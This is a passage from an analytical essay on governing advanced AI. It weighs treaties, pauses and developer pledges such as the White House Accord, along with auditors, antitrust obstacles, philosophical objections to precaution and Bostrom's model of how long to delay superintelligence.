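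ControlAI has since taken its campaign to legislators. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Their support doesn't extend to MIRI's treaty, and a national law can't reach developers abroad. Such a law could still help prepare for a treaty, because a country needs domestic powers over chips and laboratories before it can meet its treaty obligations.

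### Slowing down instead

Many people who worry about ASI would rather slow AI development than stop it. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in January 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace but doubted an international agreement was feasible.

Opponents of an AI ban argue, in part, that it would come too early. The TIME article raises the question of whether developers have to pause already when AI can do so much good, and quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who compared the debate to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920." A halt would also delay medicines and other benefits for people alive now. Safety researchers may learn more from slightly more capable models than from decades of studying old ones, and the newer models might do some of the research themselves. If chips kept accumulating during a long halt, lifting it could cause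 a sudden jump in AI capability, which would be more dangerous than gradual progress.

Scher and colleagues answer some of this directly. They propose limits on chip production and research to prevent a sudden jump. They doubt that AI can solve the alignment problem for us, because a model that could do so might already be too dangerous to trust. They concede that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but fear that it would not be enough. Nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, so a government that waits for clear evidence before acting may get it too late.

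The main disagreement is over whether AI will show its dangers through accidents that people can survive and learn from. If it will, careful progress is better than a halt because it keeps more of the benefits. But if the first unmistakable warning is a disaster that people do not survive, slowing down only postpones it. The record so far cannot settle this, since no system has yet been capable of a disaster on that scale.

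In practice, those who want to slow AI development and those who want to stop it need many of the same measures. A treaty that raised the training limit a little each year would slow development, while one that kept the limit fixed and also restricted research would come close to stopping it. Either treaty would require members to count chips, inspect data centres and agree on who sets the limit. Scher and colleagues outline a staged version of their plan that begins with a joint declaration by the United States and China and adds stricter measures later. Governments could start on it before agreeing whether to slow development or stop it.

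## Pacts and pledges by the developers themselves

Even a staged treaty has to wait for governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. The companies that build frontier AI could agree on limits much sooner. There are few of them, they usually see a dangerous ability in testing before outsiders do, and they can stop a training run without a parliament's approval. Some people think these companies should go first, as the biologists at Asilomar did in 1975.

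The ethicists who met in Budva addressed their appeal to governments and international organisations, not to developers. Their conference also led to a special issue of the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*. The Center for the Study of Bioethics' *Special Issue of JEET* lists ten pieces, on subjects from civilisational virtue to the artificial placenta, and none of their titles proposes a pact between developers and states. However, Singer and colleagues repeat Ord's worry that the race to build advanced AI will lead companies to cut corners on safety, and a pact among those companies is one obvious remedy.

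### What a pact needs

The usual obstacle to a pact between developers is the prisoner's dilemma mentioned in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Suppose two labs each choose whether to pause or race. The invented numbers below show how one lab rates each outcome, and the other lab's ratings are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
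|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each lab gets one point more by racing than by pausing, whatever its rival does. Both labs therefore race and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. A promise to pause changes nothing unless breaking it is penalized. If outsiders catch only a quarter of breaches, the penalty must be more than four points.

If both labs believe that racing alone could kill everyone, including their own staff, they might rate it at 2 instead of 4. Each would then prefer to pause, even without a penalty for racing, as long as it thought the other was more likely than not to pause. This makes a pact much easier to keep among people who believe in the danger, though a lab can't be sure what its rivals believe.

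A pact that changes conduct needs a *trigger* that everyone can recognise, an *act* that the trigger requires, an *observer* who can tell whether the act has happened, and a *penalty* for breach. It also needs *reciprocity*, meaning that each signatory's duty depends on the others keeping theirs. Reciprocity raises the 0 in the table, because a lab whose rival cheats may resume work and so loses ground only until somebody notices the cheating.

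Clothing companies have signed a pact with all five. After the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, over 200 brands joined a legally binding accord with trade unions. Independent engineers inspected the brands' suppliers and published their findings. Factories had to repair dangerous defects, and any factory that refused lost the business of every signatory, so no brand could gain by staying with a cheap, unsafe supplier. Unions could take brands to arbitration and did so twice, with one brand settling for $2.3 million.

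The accord shows that competitors can bind themselves, but the brands had an easier problem. Engineers know how to tell whether a building is sound, and the brands signed after a disaster.

### Three pledges that failed the test

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each company promised to define the risks it would consider intolerable. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

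| | OpenAI's charter | Seoul commitments | Anthropic's former pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A trustworthy rival is close to success, for example with a better-than-even chance within two years | Risk passes a threshold that the company sets | A model reaches a danger level before the matching safeguards are ready |
| Required act | Stop competing and assist; details case by case | Do not develop or deploy if safeguards cannot bring the risk down | Pause training or delay release |
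| Observer | None named | The public, through company reports that may omit commercial secrets | Mainly Anthropic's own staff and board |
| Cost for breach | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Reciprocity | None | All sign the same text, but nobody's duty depends on the others | Only as an exit: Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones |

None of these commitments carries a penalty beyond embarrassment. The trigger condition in OpenAI's charter is also unlikely ever to be met, because OpenAI would have to declare both that a competitor was about to win and that it trusted that competitor. A company still level with its rivals has a strong incentive to delay that declaration.

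The Seoul text set a deadline of February 2025 for publishing a safety framework. Most of the signatories published one, though some were late, and by March the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies that had one. Their promise not to build an intolerably dangerous model is much harder to check than the deadline, since each company decides what is intolerable and can revise its decision.

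In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge, which was the most demanding of the three. Under its new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised regular reports on the risks of its models.

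Critics replied that the pledge was supposed to withstand competition. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, worried that the new policy has no fixed point at which work must stop, a concern similar to Vredenburgh's about series of small steps.

Anthropic's reasoning is sound if less careful rivals would fill the gap. But the company had a stake in the question it was judging, and it could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise. A pledge that lapses when competitors catch up restrains a company only while it has little to lose by keeping the pledge. Anthropic would have been more honest if it had promised from the start to pause *if* named competitors did the same, and had told them what evidence would be enough.

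### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, and its signatories include Anthropic co-founders Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They are concerned that AI that does AI research could speed up progress by an amount nobody can predict.

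*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter as a request for tools to use if slowing down ever becomes necessary. The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) picked out its sentence about "the option to buy time". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials.

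thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, calls it the most important open letter in years, partly because so many insiders signed. As a pact, though, it is empty. The signatories promise nothing about their own work, so there is nothing to trigger, observe or punish. Management's help with the wording also makes it weaker evidence of independent pressure from staff.

A letter can still change what people expect of their rivals, which is all the second version of the game requires. Earlier in 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI used the same idea against the US Department of War, which they accused of pressing AI companies to abandon ethical limits on military work. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their view that dividing the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand". If a lab's leaders know that their rivals' chief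 scientists would welcome a slowdown, they have less reason to fear that proposing one would help their competitors.

The letter's signatories wanted an international effort. In September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, a smaller step than building a shared tool for slowing it.

### Evaluators inside the building

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

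That exchange is about the simplest form of reciprocity: one company takes a step it can risk taking alone, and a rival follows. It was also the easiest of the three steps, because admitting an evaluator doesn't delay a model. The evaluator is the observer that earlier pledges lacked, and would be just as useful to a later pact with a trigger and a penalty.

The Hill reported on a letter in which 13 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said that they were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone except the companies. Six of the 13 signed anonymously. The same kind of agreement would restrict an evaluator embedded in a company. To be of much use to the public, the evaluator needs access to unreleased models, a right to report dangers to somebody outside the company,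 and a contract that the company can't end because of the evaluator's findings.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

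For two months the Accord had few visible results. Then, on 3 December, officials met the signatories and agreed on dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for introducing internal controls. The controls should ensure, among other things, that models do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways".
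- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

These dates are an improvement for the same reason that the Seoul deadline was useful. In January anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor. But none of the milestones requires a company to pause or stop anything, whatever the auditor finds, and the Accord sets no penalty for breach.

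Relying on an observer also has problems. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the question of who audits the auditors. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that the Accord needs rules for auditors, because firms that do the job properly will otherwise lose work to firms that don't. Both writers are probably right, though they have a commercial interest in such rules, and Desai's company sells this kind of assessment.

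The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists had some factories audited instead by randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and whose readings were occasionally rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The companies that signed the Accord could copy this arrangement by paying into a common fund and letting somebody else assign the auditors.

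### From pledge to obligation

Developers who bind themselves by contract face two difficulties. First, American courts won't enforce a penalty far out of proportion to the loss it is supposed to cover, and the loss might be hard to show if a breach did no harm. The contract should therefore provide in advance for an order to stop. Second, the signatories might prefer to forgive one another's breaches. If all of them want to resume, they can cancel the contract, although everyone else on Earth bears the risk. Bangladesh's accord avoided this by making the unions a party, and an AI pact could give a public body or an independent trust a similar right to enforce it.

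Licence conditions work where a company already needs permission. Because a charity controlled OpenAI, the company needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. In return, the attorneys general obtained several commitments, including one to keep a safety committee that can halt the release of a model. Few developers are charities, but governments could attach a company's own safety promises to chip export licences, data-centre permits or public contracts.

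A statute applies even to companies that never made a pledge. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also makes some pledges enforceable, by requiring large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and far less for the leading developers. A company may also weaken its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore allows companies to withdraw a pledge, as Anthropic did when it changed its policy.

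Regulators can sometimes act against broken public promises without a special law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, may pursue companies that deceive consumers. It accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, obtained an order in 2012, and in 2019 secured a $5 billion penalty against the company for violating that order. A first deception usually brings an order and only a later breach brings a large fine, but with an extinction-level risk there may be no later breach to punish. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to consumers, and few people choose a chatbot because its maker has promised to pause training in the future.

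The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* would make developers legally liable for misrepresenting what their systems can do, as well as for defects. This would help against a company that hid a dangerous ability, but would do little to stop one that disclosed the danger and continued anyway.

### The obstacle of competition law

If OpenAI and Anthropic promised each other to hold back their next models, two leading competitors would be agreeing to keep products off the market, which competition law exists largely to prevent. Most companies' lawyers would strike out the promise in OpenAI's charter to "stop competing" with a rival.

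A good motive is not a reliable defence under competition law. American engineers once had a professional rule against competitive bidding, and argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, holding that people who think competition is dangerous must take their case to Congress. European law is somewhat more flexible, because it exempts agreements whose benefits reach consumers and outweigh the harm to competition. But it treats the pace of technical development as something companies must compete on. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. That agreement made cars dirtier, whereas a pause in AI would be meant to make people safer. Nobody has tested whether that difference would be enough to make a pause lawful.

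Antitrust law is strictest about reciprocal pledges. A company that decides by itself to pause is safe because it has made no agreement. But saying "we will stop if you will" is an offer to a competitor, and the FTC has brought cases over invitations to collude that nobody accepted. Anthropic's first step in September therefore carried little legal risk, while legal problems would start with Amodei's second step, coordination on pace.

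Informal government approval does not protect developers from antitrust law. In 1940, the Supreme Court held that oil companies had no immunity for a scheme to raise prices, even if officials had known about and encouraged it. An agreement about audits, like the White House Accord, is unlikely to violate antitrust law, but a pause negotiated informally at the White House might.

Antitrust law leaves developers some ways to cooperate. Companies may jointly ask a government to restrict their whole industry, as they do in the July letter, and may share methods for testing models. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the US government approve "voluntary agreements" for national defence and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Whether slowing AI counts as national defence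 is arguable, but Congress could settle the matter with a narrow exemption for pacts that a public authority has approved and can inspect. Without inspection, companies could use the exemption to divide up the market while claiming to act for safety.

### Do pledges prevent regulation or prepare it?

Miotti and Wasil argue that voluntary commitments are both an inappropriate and an insufficient response to the risk of extinction. The American chemical industry's experience supports the charge of insufficiency. The industry launched a safety programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the disaster at Bhopal, and at first it had neither outside checks nor penalties. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared companies' records and found no sign that members were cutting pollution faster than non-members, and some evidence that members were cutting it more slowly. Companies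 with poor records had a reason to join, since membership made them look better at little expense.

A pledge can also do harm by making a law seem unnecessary. A legislator who would rather not fight the industry can point to the pledge, and by the time it fails the technology may have advanced. Companies know this, which doesn't make every pledge a trick but is a reason to look at what the signatories do when legislators propose a bill.

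Defenders of voluntary pledges can point to cases where binding rules followed. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from 15 companies and then issued an executive order that, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), built on them. The order required companies to report their largest training runs to the government. California's law gives legal force to the kind of framework that companies had first written voluntarily. Amodei has also asked for legislation, and SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his view that laws requiring transparency are the right place to start. Such laws would mostly oblige Anthropic's competitors to do what Anthropic says it already does, so he gives up little by asking for them, though they may still be good policy.

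AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* marks the American order as defunct because President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The pledge had led to a rule, but a president could revoke that rule alone, while California's statute is harder to undo.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to turn the White House Accord into binding regulation. Congress would then need to know what the companies had agreed to and how well it had worked, which secrecy can make difficult. A coalition complained in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that the administration had not published its framework for reviewing frontier models, even though legislators were trying to write rules on the same subject.

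A pledge is most useful to legislators when it produces something they can reuse, such as a test that evaluators have tried on real models or a record of how often the safeguards failed. The Accord's auditors could provide this in 2027 if the companies publish the audit findings. If the reports go only to the companies' boards, Congress will have little more to work with than it had before the companies signed.

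## The objection that technological futures are open-ended

Whoever drafts a treaty limit or a test for auditors has to decide in advance what will count as dangerous. Some philosophers think nobody can do this well for technology, because its future depends on discoveries not yet made. If they are right, a binding commitment may forbid the wrong things, miss the real danger, and hold back the knowledge people would need to survive it.

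### Popper on predicting knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper developed the basic argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His targets were Marxists and others who claimed to know the laws by which history would unfold. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* sets the argument out in three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. No rational method can predict how knowledge will grow.
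3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper's reason for step 2 is that predicting a discovery in full amounts to making it. Anyone who could have predicted the exact content of the theory of relativity in 1890 would already have had the theory.

In September 1933, for example, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A diplomat drafting a treaty on dangerous technologies that week would have left out nuclear weapons after consulting Rutherford, the leading expert.

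Mises Wire objects that step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people don't know yet, then nobody knows it yet, but this doesn't prove that any such knowledge is coming. By the same reasoning, a professor could tell his students that they will get some exam questions wrong because they can't answer questions whose answers they don't know. The objection is logically correct but changes little in practice, because Mises Wire accepts that past discoveries constantly surprised people and that future ones probably will too.

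A more useful reply is that people can sometimes foresee a technology in outline. Around 1900, some people predicted television without knowing how to build it. Popper also allowed predictions about what will happen if certain conditions hold. The case for banning ASI depends on a prediction of this kind, that if anyone builds it with something like current methods, they will probably lose control of it. That prediction may be false, but Popper's argument gives no reason to think so. His argument does count against claims to know when ASI will arrive or how it will be designed, and a treaty that depended on such details would be fragile.

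### Deutsch's case against precaution

The physicist David Deutsch uses Popper's idea to argue against precaution in *The Principle of Optimism*, the end of a chapter in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He holds that every evil results from insufficient knowledge, because people can achieve anything the laws of physics permit once they know how. Their knowledge will always be incomplete, so they will always face new problems, including some that nobody foresaw. According to a passage in Goodreads' *The Beginning of Infinity Quotes*, strategies against foreseeable disasters "cannot even address the unforeseeable", and dealing with unforeseeable disasters requires rapid scientific progress and as much wealth as possible. Deutsch defines the precautionary principle as "avoiding everything not known to be safe" and calls it blind pessimism.

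COVID-19 vaccines show why this objection is serious. Scientists had worked on messenger RNA for decades, mostly with other diseases in mind, when the virus appeared. Moderna then designed a vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. If governments had banned work on synthetic RNA in 1990 because nobody could prove it safe, they would have lost a vaccine against a disease that did not yet exist.

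But this way of dealing with problems requires survivors. Deutsch himself writes that people fail because they did not know enough "in time", and after an extinction no one is left to learn more. He also tells a story about a condemned prisoner who wins a reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. The prisoner explains that a lot can happen in a year, and the horse might even talk. Deutsch uses the story to recommend openness to ideas nobody has had yet, but the prisoner is delaying his execution so that a solution has time to turn up. Supporters of a pause in AI want a delay for the same reason.

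Deutsch also objects to forecasts of doom because, according to *David Deutsch on How to Think About the Future*, he thinks it is invalid to speak of probabilities when new ideas will affect the outcome. He expects forecasts in such cases to lean towards bad outcomes. This may be because a forecaster can extend a known danger into the future but can't include a remedy nobody has invented. However, the forecaster can't include dangers nobody has invented either. If probabilities are invalid here, we also can't say that a rescue is *likely*.

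Deutsch's objection is stronger against bans that would prevent more knowledge. A ban on mirror bacteria would prevent very little, while MIRI's restrictions on AI research would prevent a great deal. If ASI really would speed up all of science, the loss could be enormous.

### Agar and Vilaça on worry

Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, also start from an "intrinsically uncertain future". They accept that ASI is possible and perhaps imminent, and mainly ask how much attention and worry it deserves.

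Agar and Vilaça draw on the psychologist Elke Weber's view that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one danger tends to mean worrying less about others. They also take the sociologist Max Weber's term "charisma", which he used for the quality that makes people treat a leader as superhuman, and apply it to threats. Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, has charisma, whereas climate change mostly doesn't. Conservation has a similar problem, since the public cares much more about the Siberian tiger than about the sandy blind mole-rat.

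Agar and Vilaça distinguish *intrinsic* causes of worry, meaning new evidence about the threat, from *extrinsic* causes, meaning everything else. The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus called Cordyceps devastates humanity, is an extrinsic cause of worry, but a good study that found the fungus infecting mice would be an intrinsic one. They think ChatGPT gave people an intrinsic reason to worry a bit more about ASI, and that some of the increase in worry came from films.

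As a remedy they propose "imagination insurance", in which humanity would list as many routes to extinction as it can, drawing on all kinds of people, before deciding which to prepare for. An insurer similarly lists the ways a holiday can go wrong before pricing a policy. Agar recalls a visit to Tonga in 2019, where people asked to think about their future did so in ways entirely unfamiliar to a Western academic.

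Agar and Vilaça deliberately don't estimate how likely a hostile ASI is, so they can't establish that people worry about it too much. They also accept that a film can bring worry about a neglected danger closer to the right level. It is uncertain whether people have only a finite pool of worry. When Darrick Evensen and colleagues compared British surveys from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic, they found little sign that worry about the pandemic had displaced concern about climate change. Agar and Vilaça add that 8.1 billion people can divide the worrying among themselves. Diplomats' and ministers' time is probably scarcer than the public's capacity for worry, as Wilson and Baum's warning about treaty fatigue suggests.

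Vilaça (2026) restated the proposal in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, a reply to Torres. He suspects that Torres fell for a charismatic threat, and writes that without evidence "our imagination can take us far from what matters". The charge is odd because Torres was asking how bad extinction by ASI would be, which doesn't depend on how likely it is.

The restatement gives more weight to evidence and less to imagination than the 2025 paper did. The two approaches are compatible if people use imagination to list possible threats and evidence to rank them. But ranking by evidence will favour old threats over new ones. Nobody can show that mirror bacteria infect mice until somebody has made the bacteria, and by then it may be too late. Experts' reasoning about how such a threat would work therefore has to count as evidence too. For ASI, there is now also some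 direct evidence, since developers have turned language models into agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

A pact that covers only ASI would demand a lot of its members and still leave other extinction threats uncovered. If ASI is dangerous, that gap is a reason to add to the pact rather than reject it. For example, the pact could require members to fund a standing search for neglected threats, and it could include a procedure for bringing new ones under its terms. Wilson's model treaty already has such a procedure. Without one, a pact might give governments the impression that they had dealt with the risk of extinction.

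### Collingridge's dilemma and the proactionary principle

Even if the search finds a threat early, governments may not be able to act on it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change early on, but at that stage nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. Once the effects are clear, people have built industries and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gives the example of a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. The commission could do something about the dust, but it had no way of foreseeing how cars would affect cities.

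Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong, and monitoring for errors, since he did not expect better forecasting to solve this problem. This advice supports trying out most technologies, but it supports caution when the risk is extinction, because releasing a self-replicating organism, or an AI model that anyone can download and keep, is among the hardest decisions to correct. A delay is much easier to correct, provided that somebody has the power to end it and a reason to do so.

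Max More, a philosopher who co-founded the transhumanist Extropy Institute, proposed the *proactionary principle* in 2004 as a rival to precaution. The principle treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable and puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict it. It says they should assess risks using the available science and ignore popular fears. They should also count the benefits that a restriction would prevent, a demand that resembles Sunstein's objection to strong precaution. Under the principle, any restriction should be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm, and decision-makers should revisit it later.

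Most of this is compatible with a treaty against extinction. The harm could hardly be larger, so a proportionate response could be severe, and review dates are sensible in any case. The disagreement is over who should bear the burden of proof when nobody knows how likely the danger is. More's answer works well for technologies whose failures people can survive, since they can learn from those failures which products are bad. But when a technology's first serious failure might cause extinction, his rule would let a developer go ahead *because* nobody had yet been able to study the danger.

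The sociologist Steve Fuller defends the proactionary approach in a 2016 article for IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He thinks humans are too weak to build a weapon that could kill everyone, and too resourceful not to recover from their mistakes. He would therefore prepare for life after a catastrophe, as the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn did when he planned for the survivors of a war that killed a quarter or half of the world's population. Even if the catastrophe never comes, he says, the inventions will improve ordinary life, and he credits Cold War planning with the internet. (The history is less tidy. Some early work on such networks did aim to survive a nuclear attack, but the builders of the internet's forerunner mainly wanted researchers to be able to share computers.)

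Planning for survivors is worthwhile if there will be some. Fuller's argument depends on a pathogen or an ASI being unable to kill everyone, but he gives no reason to think this is true. He also borrows a helpful distinction from archaeology between *reliable* tools, designed to withstand every stress their makers can anticipate, and *maintainable* tools, which users can easily repair after an unexpected failure. A treaty for an open-ended future should be maintainable.

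### The cost of delay in numbers

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) tries to calculate how long people should wait for artificial superintelligence (ASI). About 170,000 people die every day. If ASI could cure disease and ageing, then refusing to build it would also be deadly, so Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. The usual comparison to Russian roulette is misleading because a person who declines to play is safe.

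In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch they would die only as often as healthy 20-year-olds do now, which gives them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that ASI kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97.1%. If ASI added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33.3%.

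This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets the risk fall while people wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before ASI (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after it (1/1,400). The risk starts at *p*₀ and shrinks to *P*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(−*rt*) after *t* years, where *r* measures how fast safety research reduces it. A launch at time *t* gives an expected

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *P*(*t*))/*m*₁

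years of life. The first term counts the years people live while waiting. The second counts the years after launch, for people who are still alive, if the launch goes well. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the delays that maximise *E*, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
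| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Rearranging Bostrom's solution gives the level of risk at which people should launch, which is (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If the risk falls by 10% a year, this threshold is 18.6%. People facing an initial risk of 20% would therefore wait eight months and then launch with an 18.6% chance of killing everyone.

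The model also greatly overstates how many people die during a short delay. A death rate of 1/40 would mean about 205 million deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population. The figures differ because he assumes a constant death rate, whereas most people die old, so most of those now alive would survive a delay of a few years. Using 0.76% in his formula lowers the acceptable risk from 18.6% to about 6% and lengthens the eight-month delay to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the delay is still closer to a decade than to a year.

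The length of the justified delay also depends on other assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the year before, a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies a delay of 29 years, whereas the table gives no delay for that risk. The case for an earlier launch is stronger if life after ASI would be much better as well as longer, or if priority goes to the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait.

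The most important assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that only people now alive count. Bostrom states this openly and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. In a reply in the paper's online discussion, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom says he would not "all-things-considered endorse" this stance. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* counted all possible future people equally, and concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. So the best delay is a few months or millions of years, depending on whose lives count. Few people hold either view in its pure form. Most care about their grandchildren's generation but would be reluctant to sacrifice everyone now alive for people in the distant future.

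The calculation also omits consent. Whoever launches ASI decides for everyone, including people who would rather not risk their remaining 40 years, whereas a patient who chooses surgery decides only for herself. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

That is a little unfair to Bostrom's practical advice, which is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would have developers move quickly until they can build a system of this kind, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest during that pause, because researchers would have the real system to study. Competitors would have to be restrained in the meantime, and he suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that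 their main data centres are idle. So even this case against delay depends on an agreement between rivals, and the inspectors would have to be ready before the dangerous system was ready.

Bostrom also lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. One is that it never ends, because each time a launch date arrives, it seems wiser to wait a little longer. A ban can therefore become entrenched, as Collingridge said technologies do, so it needs regular reviews.

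### Rules for things nobody has invented

Treaty drafters have known about the problem of unforeseen inventions for a long time. The general-purpose criterion in the biological and chemical weapons conventions is their best answer to it. The biological convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", however anyone produces them. Genetic engineering was then only just beginning, yet the members have since confirmed that the ban covers its products. (The Soviet Union secretly broke the convention, but poor drafting was not the reason.)

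The chemical convention combines the same criterion with three lists, or schedules, of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. In March 2018 attackers poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. The general-purpose criterion already made it illegal to use Novichoks as weapons, but members had no duty to declare them because they were not on the schedules. In November 2019 the members agreed by consensus to extend the schedules for the first time, adding the Novichok families, and the change took effect in June 2020.

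The update came 27 months after the attack. A Soviet chemist, Vil Mirzayanov, had revealed the Novichok programme in the early 1990s and published chemical structures in 2008, so lack of foresight explains little of the delay. Governments knew about the gap and left it open until somebody used the weapon. A treaty against extinction cannot wait for a weapon to be used, so it would need to require its members to review the lists on a fixed schedule.

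The Montreal Protocol shows that members can revise a treaty before its limits are out of date, so they do not have to foresee what they will later learn. In 1987 they agreed to halve production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. Scientific panels report to them at least every four years, and members can tighten an existing limit without new ratification.

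The 1996 London Protocol on dumping at sea deals with the unknown more strictly. Its members prohibit dumping everything except the materials on a short list, so dumping a new kind of waste is illegal until they decide otherwise. Even this ban did not clearly cover fertilising the ocean with iron to absorb carbon dioxide, because people who do it can say they are placing the iron for a purpose other than disposal. After a businessman arranged for about 100 tonnes of iron compound to be put into the Pacific off Canada in 2012, the members adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering. It would ban ocean fertilisation except for legitimate research with a permit, and would let members add other techniques to an annex later.

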